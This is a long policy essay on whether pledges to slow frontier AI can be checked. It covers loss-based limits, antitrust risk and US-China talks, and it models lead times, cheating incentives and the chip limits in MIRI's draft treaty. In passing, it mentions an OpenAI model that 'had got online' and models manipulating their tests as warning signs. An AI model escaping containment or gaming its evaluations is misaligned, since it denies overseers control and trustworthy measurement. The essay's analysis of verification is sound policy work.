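The baseline depends on what caused the acceleration. gw thinks it may have been a one-off. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March as two years of research bearing fruit at once. In that case, OpenAI would soon finish catching up and the loss would fall more slowly anyway, which the company could present as restraint. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, progress would accelerate further without a slowdown, and even holding it to the recent speed would take real effort.

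The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the acceleration also comes from the way it was measured, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI admits that its test contains little text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes that blog, doubts that the measurement explains the result. He notes that OpenAI's models hardly improved by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although other kinds of training made them far more capable.

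Measures of capability give different dates for the change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's thread that now also covers METR's recent work, finds that ECI's growth rate roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. All of these changes came before the pledge, but a company that could choose its baseline afterwards would have several options.

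### The evidence since September

New models are the easiest thing to watch, but their release dates are weak evidence of whether a company has slowed down. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September but was selling its successor by mid-November, and Google had released its Gemini 4 models by the end of October. Most people would expect fewer releases from an industry that had slowed down, but much of the training for these models probably happened before the pledge. A long gap between releases would be just as ambiguous, because the company might have slowed down, run into technical trouble, or kept its best model for its own researchers.

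Computing capacity responds even more slowly. Companies order chips months before they switch them on and plan data centres years ahead, so growth this winter mostly reflects decisions from before September. They also need chips to serve customers. Continued growth is therefore compatible with everything the companies promised, but cancelled orders would be good evidence of a slowdown because cancelling is expensive. A company could also speed up its research without adding chips. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently.

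The companies' finances show no sign of a slowdown either. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic aiming for more than $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Altman did postpone OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Such a delay can be costly, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a post on X, but OpenAI can still buy chips with money from private investors.

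The evidence most awkward for Anthropic is its own filing to investors in early November, in which it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy at which AI has doubled the speed of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's assessment of the company as showing that it had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment. METR was more cautious, because much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

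Eight weeks after its chief executive called for slower progress, Anthropic told investors that progress might soon count as twice as fast as the old rate. This does not strictly contradict the pledge, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and Anthropic might have gone faster without the pledge. But readers who expected the essay to change something by November had good reason to be disappointed.

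One measure of AI progress did grow much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied, but wrong forecasts explain this better than restraint does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success from June to October. The forecasts were already far off, since an estimate based on public tests was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and the period began three months before the pledge.

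Better tests might help in time, but they are getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### A promise that could fail

Pachocki's proposal avoids the problem of the missing baseline by limiting how capable models become instead of how fast they improve. According to Kaplan's summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Whether a model's loss is below 0.70 doesn't depend on what the company would otherwise have done.

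A limit on loss is also easier to obey than the 2023 letter's request not to train models more powerful than GPT-4, because developers can watch the loss fall during a training run and stop when it approaches the limit. A limit on speed would be harder to check. After three months at half the recent speed, a company's loss would differ by only about 0.02 from what it would have been at full speed, and ordinary variation between models might hide that difference.

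Kaplan, who answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, thinks a limit on loss alone would have serious drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company at the limit would have good reason to focus on reinforcement learning. It could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and jump ahead once the limit was lifted.

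Losses per token are also hard to compare between companies, because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's tokens average four characters and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token, while company B's average five characters and its model has a loss of 1.00. B's model looks worse per token, but its loss per character is 1.00 / 5 = 0.20, compared with 0.90 / 4 = 0.225 for A's, so B's model is the better predictor. A shared limit would have to measure loss per character or byte, using the same text for every company.

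Nobody knows which limit would be safe, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 could be needlessly strict, or it could take effect far too late. This uncertainty is a good reason to combine the limit with tests of what the models can do and to let evaluators tighten it, but it doesn't make the limit harder to check.

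A testable promise might read as follows, with invented figures throughout:

> Until 31 December 2027, the company and its subsidiaries will not train any model below a loss of 0.70 on a test that an outside evaluator keeps secret. They will use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning on any model and its descendants. The evaluator may lift either limit after confirming that the company's monitoring catches 95% of staged misbehaviour. Every three months the evaluator will publish each new model's loss, reinforcement learning total, scores on agreed tests and training dates. The company will give ninety days' notice of any change.

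The evaluator has to run the test because a company near the limit would benefit from a bad score. Publishing the training dates would settle the question about GPT-6.2. The company would break this promise if it trained a model past either limit without permission, and refusing to let the evaluator measure a model should also count as a breach. The promise would still not cover progress from better tools around the models, and it would depend on the evaluator seeing every model.

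### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded to the September endorsements late the same night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulations written to suit itself. Large AI companies might, for example, welcome expensive safety duties that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

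The dare is a poor falsification signal, even though it names an observation in advance, as a good one should. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first, for the reason Anthropic gave in June, so refusal is likely whether or not the company is sincere. Sacks also gave no measure or deadline. When the accord came, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, although nothing in its four layers required them to slow down.

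Some people who want more regulation also make the charge of self-interest. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, said in June that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, because no government backs the evaluators and Anthropic could offer them far better-paid jobs.

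Altman replied to the dare that OpenAI did not need to wait. OpenAI did stop some training eight days after the endorsements, but it was responding to a model that had got online. Anthropic could point to METR's team, which makes a slowdown easier to check but is not itself a slowdown. Altman's answer leaves OpenAI with fewer excuses for waiting than Anthropic, because Amodei had said openly that the step on speed depended on other companies and on governments.

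Amodei has a stronger case on regulatory capture. The November essay argues that American states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking friendly regulation would normally oppose both positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both but calls the safety standards that Anthropic presents as a model for the industry "woefully inadequate". Karpf could accept all this and still object that Anthropic is asking for rules it already follows. But a company could profit from a limit on the speed of AI development and still obey it, so its motives can't settle whether it has slowed down.

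### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because customers may end up paying more for less. A company may slow down on its own or copy a rival that has done so, as long as the two have not agreed on it. An antitrust lawsuit therefore depends largely on evidence of an agreement, and customers who win one can collect three times their losses.

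The steps needed for a pause would also serve as such evidence. The companies would have to agree on a common limit and a starting date, show one another figures on their training, and decide what happens if one of them cheats. A cautious lawyer would tell them to keep their statements general and their numbers private. Nobody can test general statements, so the lawsuit gives the companies a respectable reason to leave their promises as vague as they were in September. It could have this effect even if the subscribers lose, because the companies might have to hand over internal messages during the case.

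Pachocki's proposal may be legally safer because each company would adopt the limits individually, but each could also drop them without breaking an agreement. An evaluator could reduce the legal risk further by collecting every company's figures and publishing only whether each was within its limit, so that rivals never saw one another's plans. The companies would still need a way to arrive at the same limit.

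Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, the companies would know what the government did not intend to prosecute, but customers could still sue, as they did in this case. A law that set the speed limit itself would protect the companies much better, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. The accord is voluntary and changes no law, so it does not provide this protection.

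Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that cites antitrust law is worried about it or using it as an excuse. One test would be whether the company asks the Justice Department to review a draft limit with specific numbers and publishes the department's answer.

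## The United States and China: defection by a state

The last step of Amodei's plan is an agreement with China, which companies can't make by themselves. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to talk about its risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither agreed to stop or slow anything.

### What the two governments have agreed

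American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares that meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no major agreements in the public record. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

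The most specific commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington that September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views", with a round in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House published almost the same text. The White House version called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and scheduled the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November.

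Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

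Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could help prepare for a pause, since two governments that measure models differently would struggle to agree on a limit.

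The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that Trump gave no details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" ones.

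China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China had already used the phrase in September, so it was not a new concession. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no written statement from either side that included the military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). If China ever let AI launch an attack, it could deny having promised not to.

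### What a declared pause would add

If an American or Chinese company began the largest training run in history tomorrow, its government would not be breaking any promise to the other. The only dated commitment in the September texts is to hold another meeting. A pause would need a limit, a start date, a baseline and rules of evidence, and each government would have to answer for companies it may not own.

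Each side could check whether the other's government had given itself the power to stop private training runs. An American president would probably need a new law to stop them for long, and Congress passes laws in public. If the United States declared a pause and a year later no law or order obliged any company to comply, China could reasonably conclude that the pause was not being enforced. Chinese officials can instruct companies without publishing the instruction, so American monitors would learn less from the absence of a published Chinese law.

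The agreement would also have to cover computing abroad. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. In November a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine countries (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). A limit that applied only within the United States and China would leave out data centres in all of these other countries.

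The incident channel could become more useful under a pause. If American analysts saw a Chinese data centre suddenly double its power use, they could ask about it the same day, before anyone in Washington made a public accusation. This would work only if someone in Beijing had the authority to answer.

### Signs that a state is leaving

The difficulty with open withdrawal is recognising the decision early, when the signs still have other explanations.

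| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice of withdrawal | Bargaining for better terms | Whether the state also moves staff and chips to training |
| Refused inspection | Fear of spying, or unrelated military work at the site | Whether it offers another date or method |
| Public crash programme | Spending on chip factories, inference or permitted research | Whether the plans include training above the limit |
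| New demands on chips | Ordinary trade bargaining | Whether it makes compliance depend on the answer |

Even a formal notice can be ambiguous. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, obtained talks with the United States, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed to owe only one more day's notice. An AI pause agreement could prevent this by requiring a full new notice period after any suspended withdrawal.

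A refused inspection is more worrying if the refusal lasts, because the operator can use the time to finish a training run or move the results. An agreement could let a government postpone a visit for, say, three days without giving a reason, and treat a longer delay as a breach.

A crash programme in chip-making is weak evidence that a government plans to leave a pause if it would have launched the programme anyway. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect American restrictions to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, so China would probably spend heavily on chip-making whether or not it planned to leave.

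Disputes over chips show how easily each side could misread the other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was building up its own industry. If a pause had been in force, Chinese officials might have suspected the Americans of using it to widen their lead, and American officials might have suspected China of preparing to do without the United States. Both governments did these things with no pause in force, so the same actions during a pause would not by themselves show that either had abandoned it.

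### How long a lead lasts

A government deciding whether it can afford to slow down needs to know how long its lead would last. Suppose that the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival needs L months to reach the leader's present position. The leader then slows to a fraction s of the rival's speed. In each month the rival makes one month's progress and the leader makes only s, so the gap shrinks by 1 − s:

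months until the rival catches up = L / (1 − s)

A six-month lead lasts six months if the leader stops, a year if it moves at half the rival's speed, and two years if it moves at three quarters of the rival's speed.

Slowing down gently makes the lead last longer than stopping does, but it doesn't increase the total delay. A leader that works at half speed for twelve months ends up six months behind where it would have been, as does one that stops completely for six months. If a leader is L months ahead and would otherwise have moved at its rival's speed, it can delay its own progress by L months in total before it loses the lead. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" by pacing. For that, American companies would need a lead of at least a year, or China would have to slow down too.

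Estimates of the American lead differ widely. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking ability.

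The gap in data centres is larger still. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If capacity at the Chinese site doubled every nine months, the rate at which Epoch AI thinks worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing, the site would need about 35 months (3.8 doublings) to match Colossus 2's current capacity.

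| Measure of the gap | L | Lead if the leader stops | At half speed | At three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (Raschka) | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6½ months | 6½ months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Largest data centres (calculated from Epoch AI) | 35 months | 35 months | 70 months | 140 months |

These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A model can do well on general tests and less well at hacking. Raschka and Epoch AI both compared models that the public can use, but the leading American companies keep stronger ones to themselves, so the real gap may be larger than either figure. The data-centre estimate compares only two sites, and a company can train on computing power it rents elsewhere. Chinese developers can also partly make up for a shortage of chips with better methods or with distillation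 (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

The gap in models is the better guide to how soon China could match today's American systems. The gap in computing matters more after that, because distillation helps a developer much less once it has caught up and has no stronger model to learn from. If American developers paused, China might catch up within months and then advance slowly. That is a guess, though, and a government responsible for national security would probably plan for the three-month figure.

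Amodei's forecast depends on slowing China down. In a post on 6 December, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei expects regulation to slow AI in democracies while export controls, better security at AI companies and action against distillation slow it in China. If American companies move at half their old speed and China moves at three quarters of that old speed, a six-month American lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and lasts two years. The American companies then have two years to do what would have been one year's work. The extra year is the lower end of what Amodei wants.

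Theft would change all these calculations. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. If one of them copied the best American model, China would immediately match the United States in models, although it would still have fewer chips to run them on.

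### When cheating pays

Governments in a pause have to decide repeatedly whether to keep to it. Game theorists call this a repeated game. A government tempted to cheat today may hold back because it would lose the other side's cooperation later.

Let g be what a government gains from each month of secret training, and p the chance that monitors catch it in any given month. Let V be what it loses when they do, including the rest of the pause and any sanctions. Monitors take 1/p months on average to catch the cheating, so it pays when:

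g / p > V

Suppose that a state gains g = 1 for each month it cheats and loses V = 10 when it is caught. A monitoring system that catches 80% of breaches within a year has about a 12.5% chance of catching a breach each month, and takes eight months on average to do so. The state would gain 8 and lose 10, so it does better by complying. A system that catches only 20% within a year takes about 54 months on average, so the state would gain about 54 and still lose only 10. To deter it, sanctions would have to be more than five times as severe.

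A fixed end date weakens the deterrent. As the date approaches, there is less of the pause left to lose, so V shrinks. Even with the better monitors, a government gains by cheating once V falls below 8, and if it expects its rival to cheat at the end, it has a reason to cheat a little sooner. Penalties that outlast the pause, such as the loss of a trade agreement, would help.

A harsh rule, such as one under which both governments abandon the pause at the first alarm, could end a pause that nobody had broken. If the monitors had a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of this happening within ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

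The calculation also assumes that the two countries will keep dealing with each other after the breach. Some people in both countries may believe that the first state with superintelligence will win a permanent advantage. If they are right, a state that cheats and finishes in time need not fear later punishment, so monitors must catch the project before it succeeds. The system that catches 80% of breaches within a year would miss a six-month project about 45% of the time.

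But a government that expected to lose control of such a system would gain nothing by building it first. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes this the basis for an agreement. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy.

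Wagman would have the governments agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating tests, and slow specified kinds of work when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. This avoids the problem of defining "slower" and requires less of each government until danger is visible. But most of the warning signs would appear first inside companies. An American official would have to learn from somebody in China that a Chinese model had begun to manipulate its tests. A foreign government has a better chance of noticing unusual growth in computing, which Wagman also lists as a warning sign.

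### Monitoring that reveals too much

Better monitoring raises p, but even governments that want a pause often won't accept as much monitoring as possible, for a reason Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state needs to see enough of its rival's weapons programme to be confident that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack the rival or gain some other advantage. If one state needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

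One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Iraqi government had reason to fear that inspections would show its enemies where to strike. Khrushchev had a similar worry about test-ban inspectors.

In AI, each side has its own secrets to protect. An inspector in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models or how to steal one, while an inspector in a Chinese data centre might learn which buildings an attacker should target. China's inspectors would also want to be sure that the Americans, who are ahead, were not secretly extending their lead during the pause, so they might ask for more access than the Americans would want in return.

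Export controls make the conflict worse. A pause would require China to declare its chips, and some of them may have reached China in violation of American rules. An honest declaration could lead the United States to punish the suppliers and close the supply route. After the November restrictions, Chinese companies would have a similar reason to hide computing that they rent abroad. A workable agreement would probably have to bar the use of declarations to enforce export controls, and American politicians would find that hard to defend.

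Coe and Vaynman's argument doesn't rule out a deal, because it depends on how much a verification method reveals relative to the reassurance it gives. A monitor who can confirm only that a site did no large training run requires the owner to disclose much less than one who reads every file. Shih and colleagues work on this problem by examining how to turn broad aims for AI into "concrete, checkable claims", and they group the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Narrower claims should be easier for both governments to accept, but they also leave more room for forbidden work that the claims don't cover.

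### Whether China and the United States could agree

According to International Business Times, Amodei wrote in the same post on 6 December that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that both should join a worldwide pause if it included China and the parties could verify it. Amodei thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of sustaining it for long. A month earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The new position is more favourable to a pause, but it commits Anthropic to very little because Amodei doesn't expect the conditions to be met.

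The leaders' public statements support the pessimists. Both rebuffed the American industry's calls to slow down in September (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

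Chinese officials talk more readily about cooperation, but they want it on different terms. 吴 and 冯 (2026), in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, report that the foreign ministry is willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue but regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. When asked about the American supply-chain agreement, the ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups. Beijing would be hard to persuade to join a pause that Washington had designed with its allies. The commentators quoted by Asia Times also say that the Americans wanted the September summit because they feared losing the race. Anyone who believes that will see a proposed pause as an attempt to stop China from winning.

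Two Chinese universities were more hopeful after the Beijing summit in May. Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", and Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that keeping communication channels open may itself reduce risk. Neither was writing about a halt to training, so their optimism is better evidence that China will keep talking than that it would accept a limit.

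*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. In the repeated game, China would lose little if such an agreement collapsed, so V would be small and the temptation to cheat would be large. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

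Pressure might get China to sign, but China can apply pressure too. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which cut the supply to the United States and other countries. A threat to withhold chips also works only while there is something left to withhold. The United States has already restricted the best chips, and China is ordering few of the second-best. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the dispute over chips as unresolved. Once China can make enough good chips itself, a pause that depended on the threat would lose its main support.

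An offer might last longer than a threat. The United States could let China buy better chips for inference, at sites open to inspectors, for as long as both sides complied. China would then have something to lose every month, which raises V, and the inspectors would get regular access. But the same chips can train models, so China could keep them and leave the agreement. Each shipment would have to be small enough that the United States could accept losing it.

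The two governments probably won't agree to a pause soon, but smaller promises would still show how each behaves under a specific commitment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they named the officials who will staff the incident channel and set a deadline for answering an alert, each government could at least tell when the other had failed to answer on time.

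## A proposed treaty to halt training, and the counting of chips

MIRI's draft treaty would stop large training runs, whereas nothing Trump and Xi have agreed would stop any. The draft is detailed enough to show what inspectors would have to count. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses its fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join later. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out.

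The treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, with its code and data, and could start it only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Other articles would restrict research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

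These limits are low. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the treaty would forbid a run even a fifth of that size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would also have been over the limit. People could keep using both models. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because developers keep getting more capability out of each FLOP.

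Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

### Suspicions and vetoes

Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would at first consist of the American and Chinese governments and would act only when both agreed. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, keep a list of approved training methods and receive reports from whistleblowers. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

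A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the accuser could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most twenty of these inspections a year, about as many as the Americans wanted in the test-ban talks of 1960.

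These deadlines are short for a treaty, but a training run can finish within them. In the six days between the first question and the inspectors' arrival, about 4,900 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could start and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Other governments could watch the site and search vehicles during the last 24 hours. This would make it harder to remove chips but would do little to stop someone from sending the finished model out over a cable.

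The veto is a bigger weakness. Because the Council needs consensus, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one of an American site. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft could similarly let an inspection go ahead unless both governments objected. Without that change, if one government blocked an inspection, the other would learn only that it had refused, which is at least a reason for suspicion.

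A government blocked by a veto would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it knew with both countries. A member with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could also impose sanctions on its own and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the chips. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. These threats might deter a small country, but it's hard to imagine either of these two nuclear powers keeping that promise after a strike on its own territory.

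A member could leave by giving twelve months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that has decided to resume training has little reason to comply. The draft's commentary describes withdrawal as hard to control and mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each of the two governments permanently shut off the other's clusters.

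### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections might expose secrets. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

Letting countries keep their chips also has a drawback, because a country that openly abandoned the treaty could return to training quickly. If members had dismantled their chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries much longer to intervene. MIRI chose the milder version so that people could keep benefiting from existing models.

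In 2025 the authors believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it straight away. One assumption behind that judgement now looks weaker. The treaty mainly controls training, and they write that governments would also have to control inference once an existing model could do a substantial share of AI research. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI doubling the speed of progress. If companies already have models that can do that much research, a treaty signed today would need rules on what those models may do, which the authors expect would require more invasive monitoring.

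### What the limits mean in chips and days

The time a cluster needs to reach a FLOP limit is the limit divided by the cluster's working speed. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the format the treaty uses to compare chips, together perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (needs approval) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
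|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times for sixteen chips, 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on an H100. By either estimate, somebody training a forbidden new model on an unregistered cluster would have to keep it secret for years, so sixteen chips is a sensible threshold for new models.

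The registration threshold works less well for existing models. The same unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s could exceed the 10²³ limit on further training in six months, or in about 73 days on the paper's assumptions. Limited memory would make this harder for the largest models. The cluster has 1,280 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion parameters would fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, before any training began. But many capable models are smaller, and anyone can download some of them. To get the same five-year margin for existing models, the drafters would have to require registration above one or two chips, which nobody could enforce.

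The 10²² FLOP limit would affect honest researchers most. A group with a thousand H100s would reach it in seven hours, so it might need approval from two governments several times a week, and either could refuse. The Technical Body could spare some researchers by exempting fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

The nuclear-style inventory that Krawec examined needs a record of every chip. Under the treaty, the record for each new chip would begin at the factory. Inspectors would have few companies to watch, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from manufacture to a registered building.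 If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

They would also need access to factories in China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the rated speed of its chips. Records from Nvidia and its suppliers would not include Huawei's chips.

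For chips already in use, inspectors would start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

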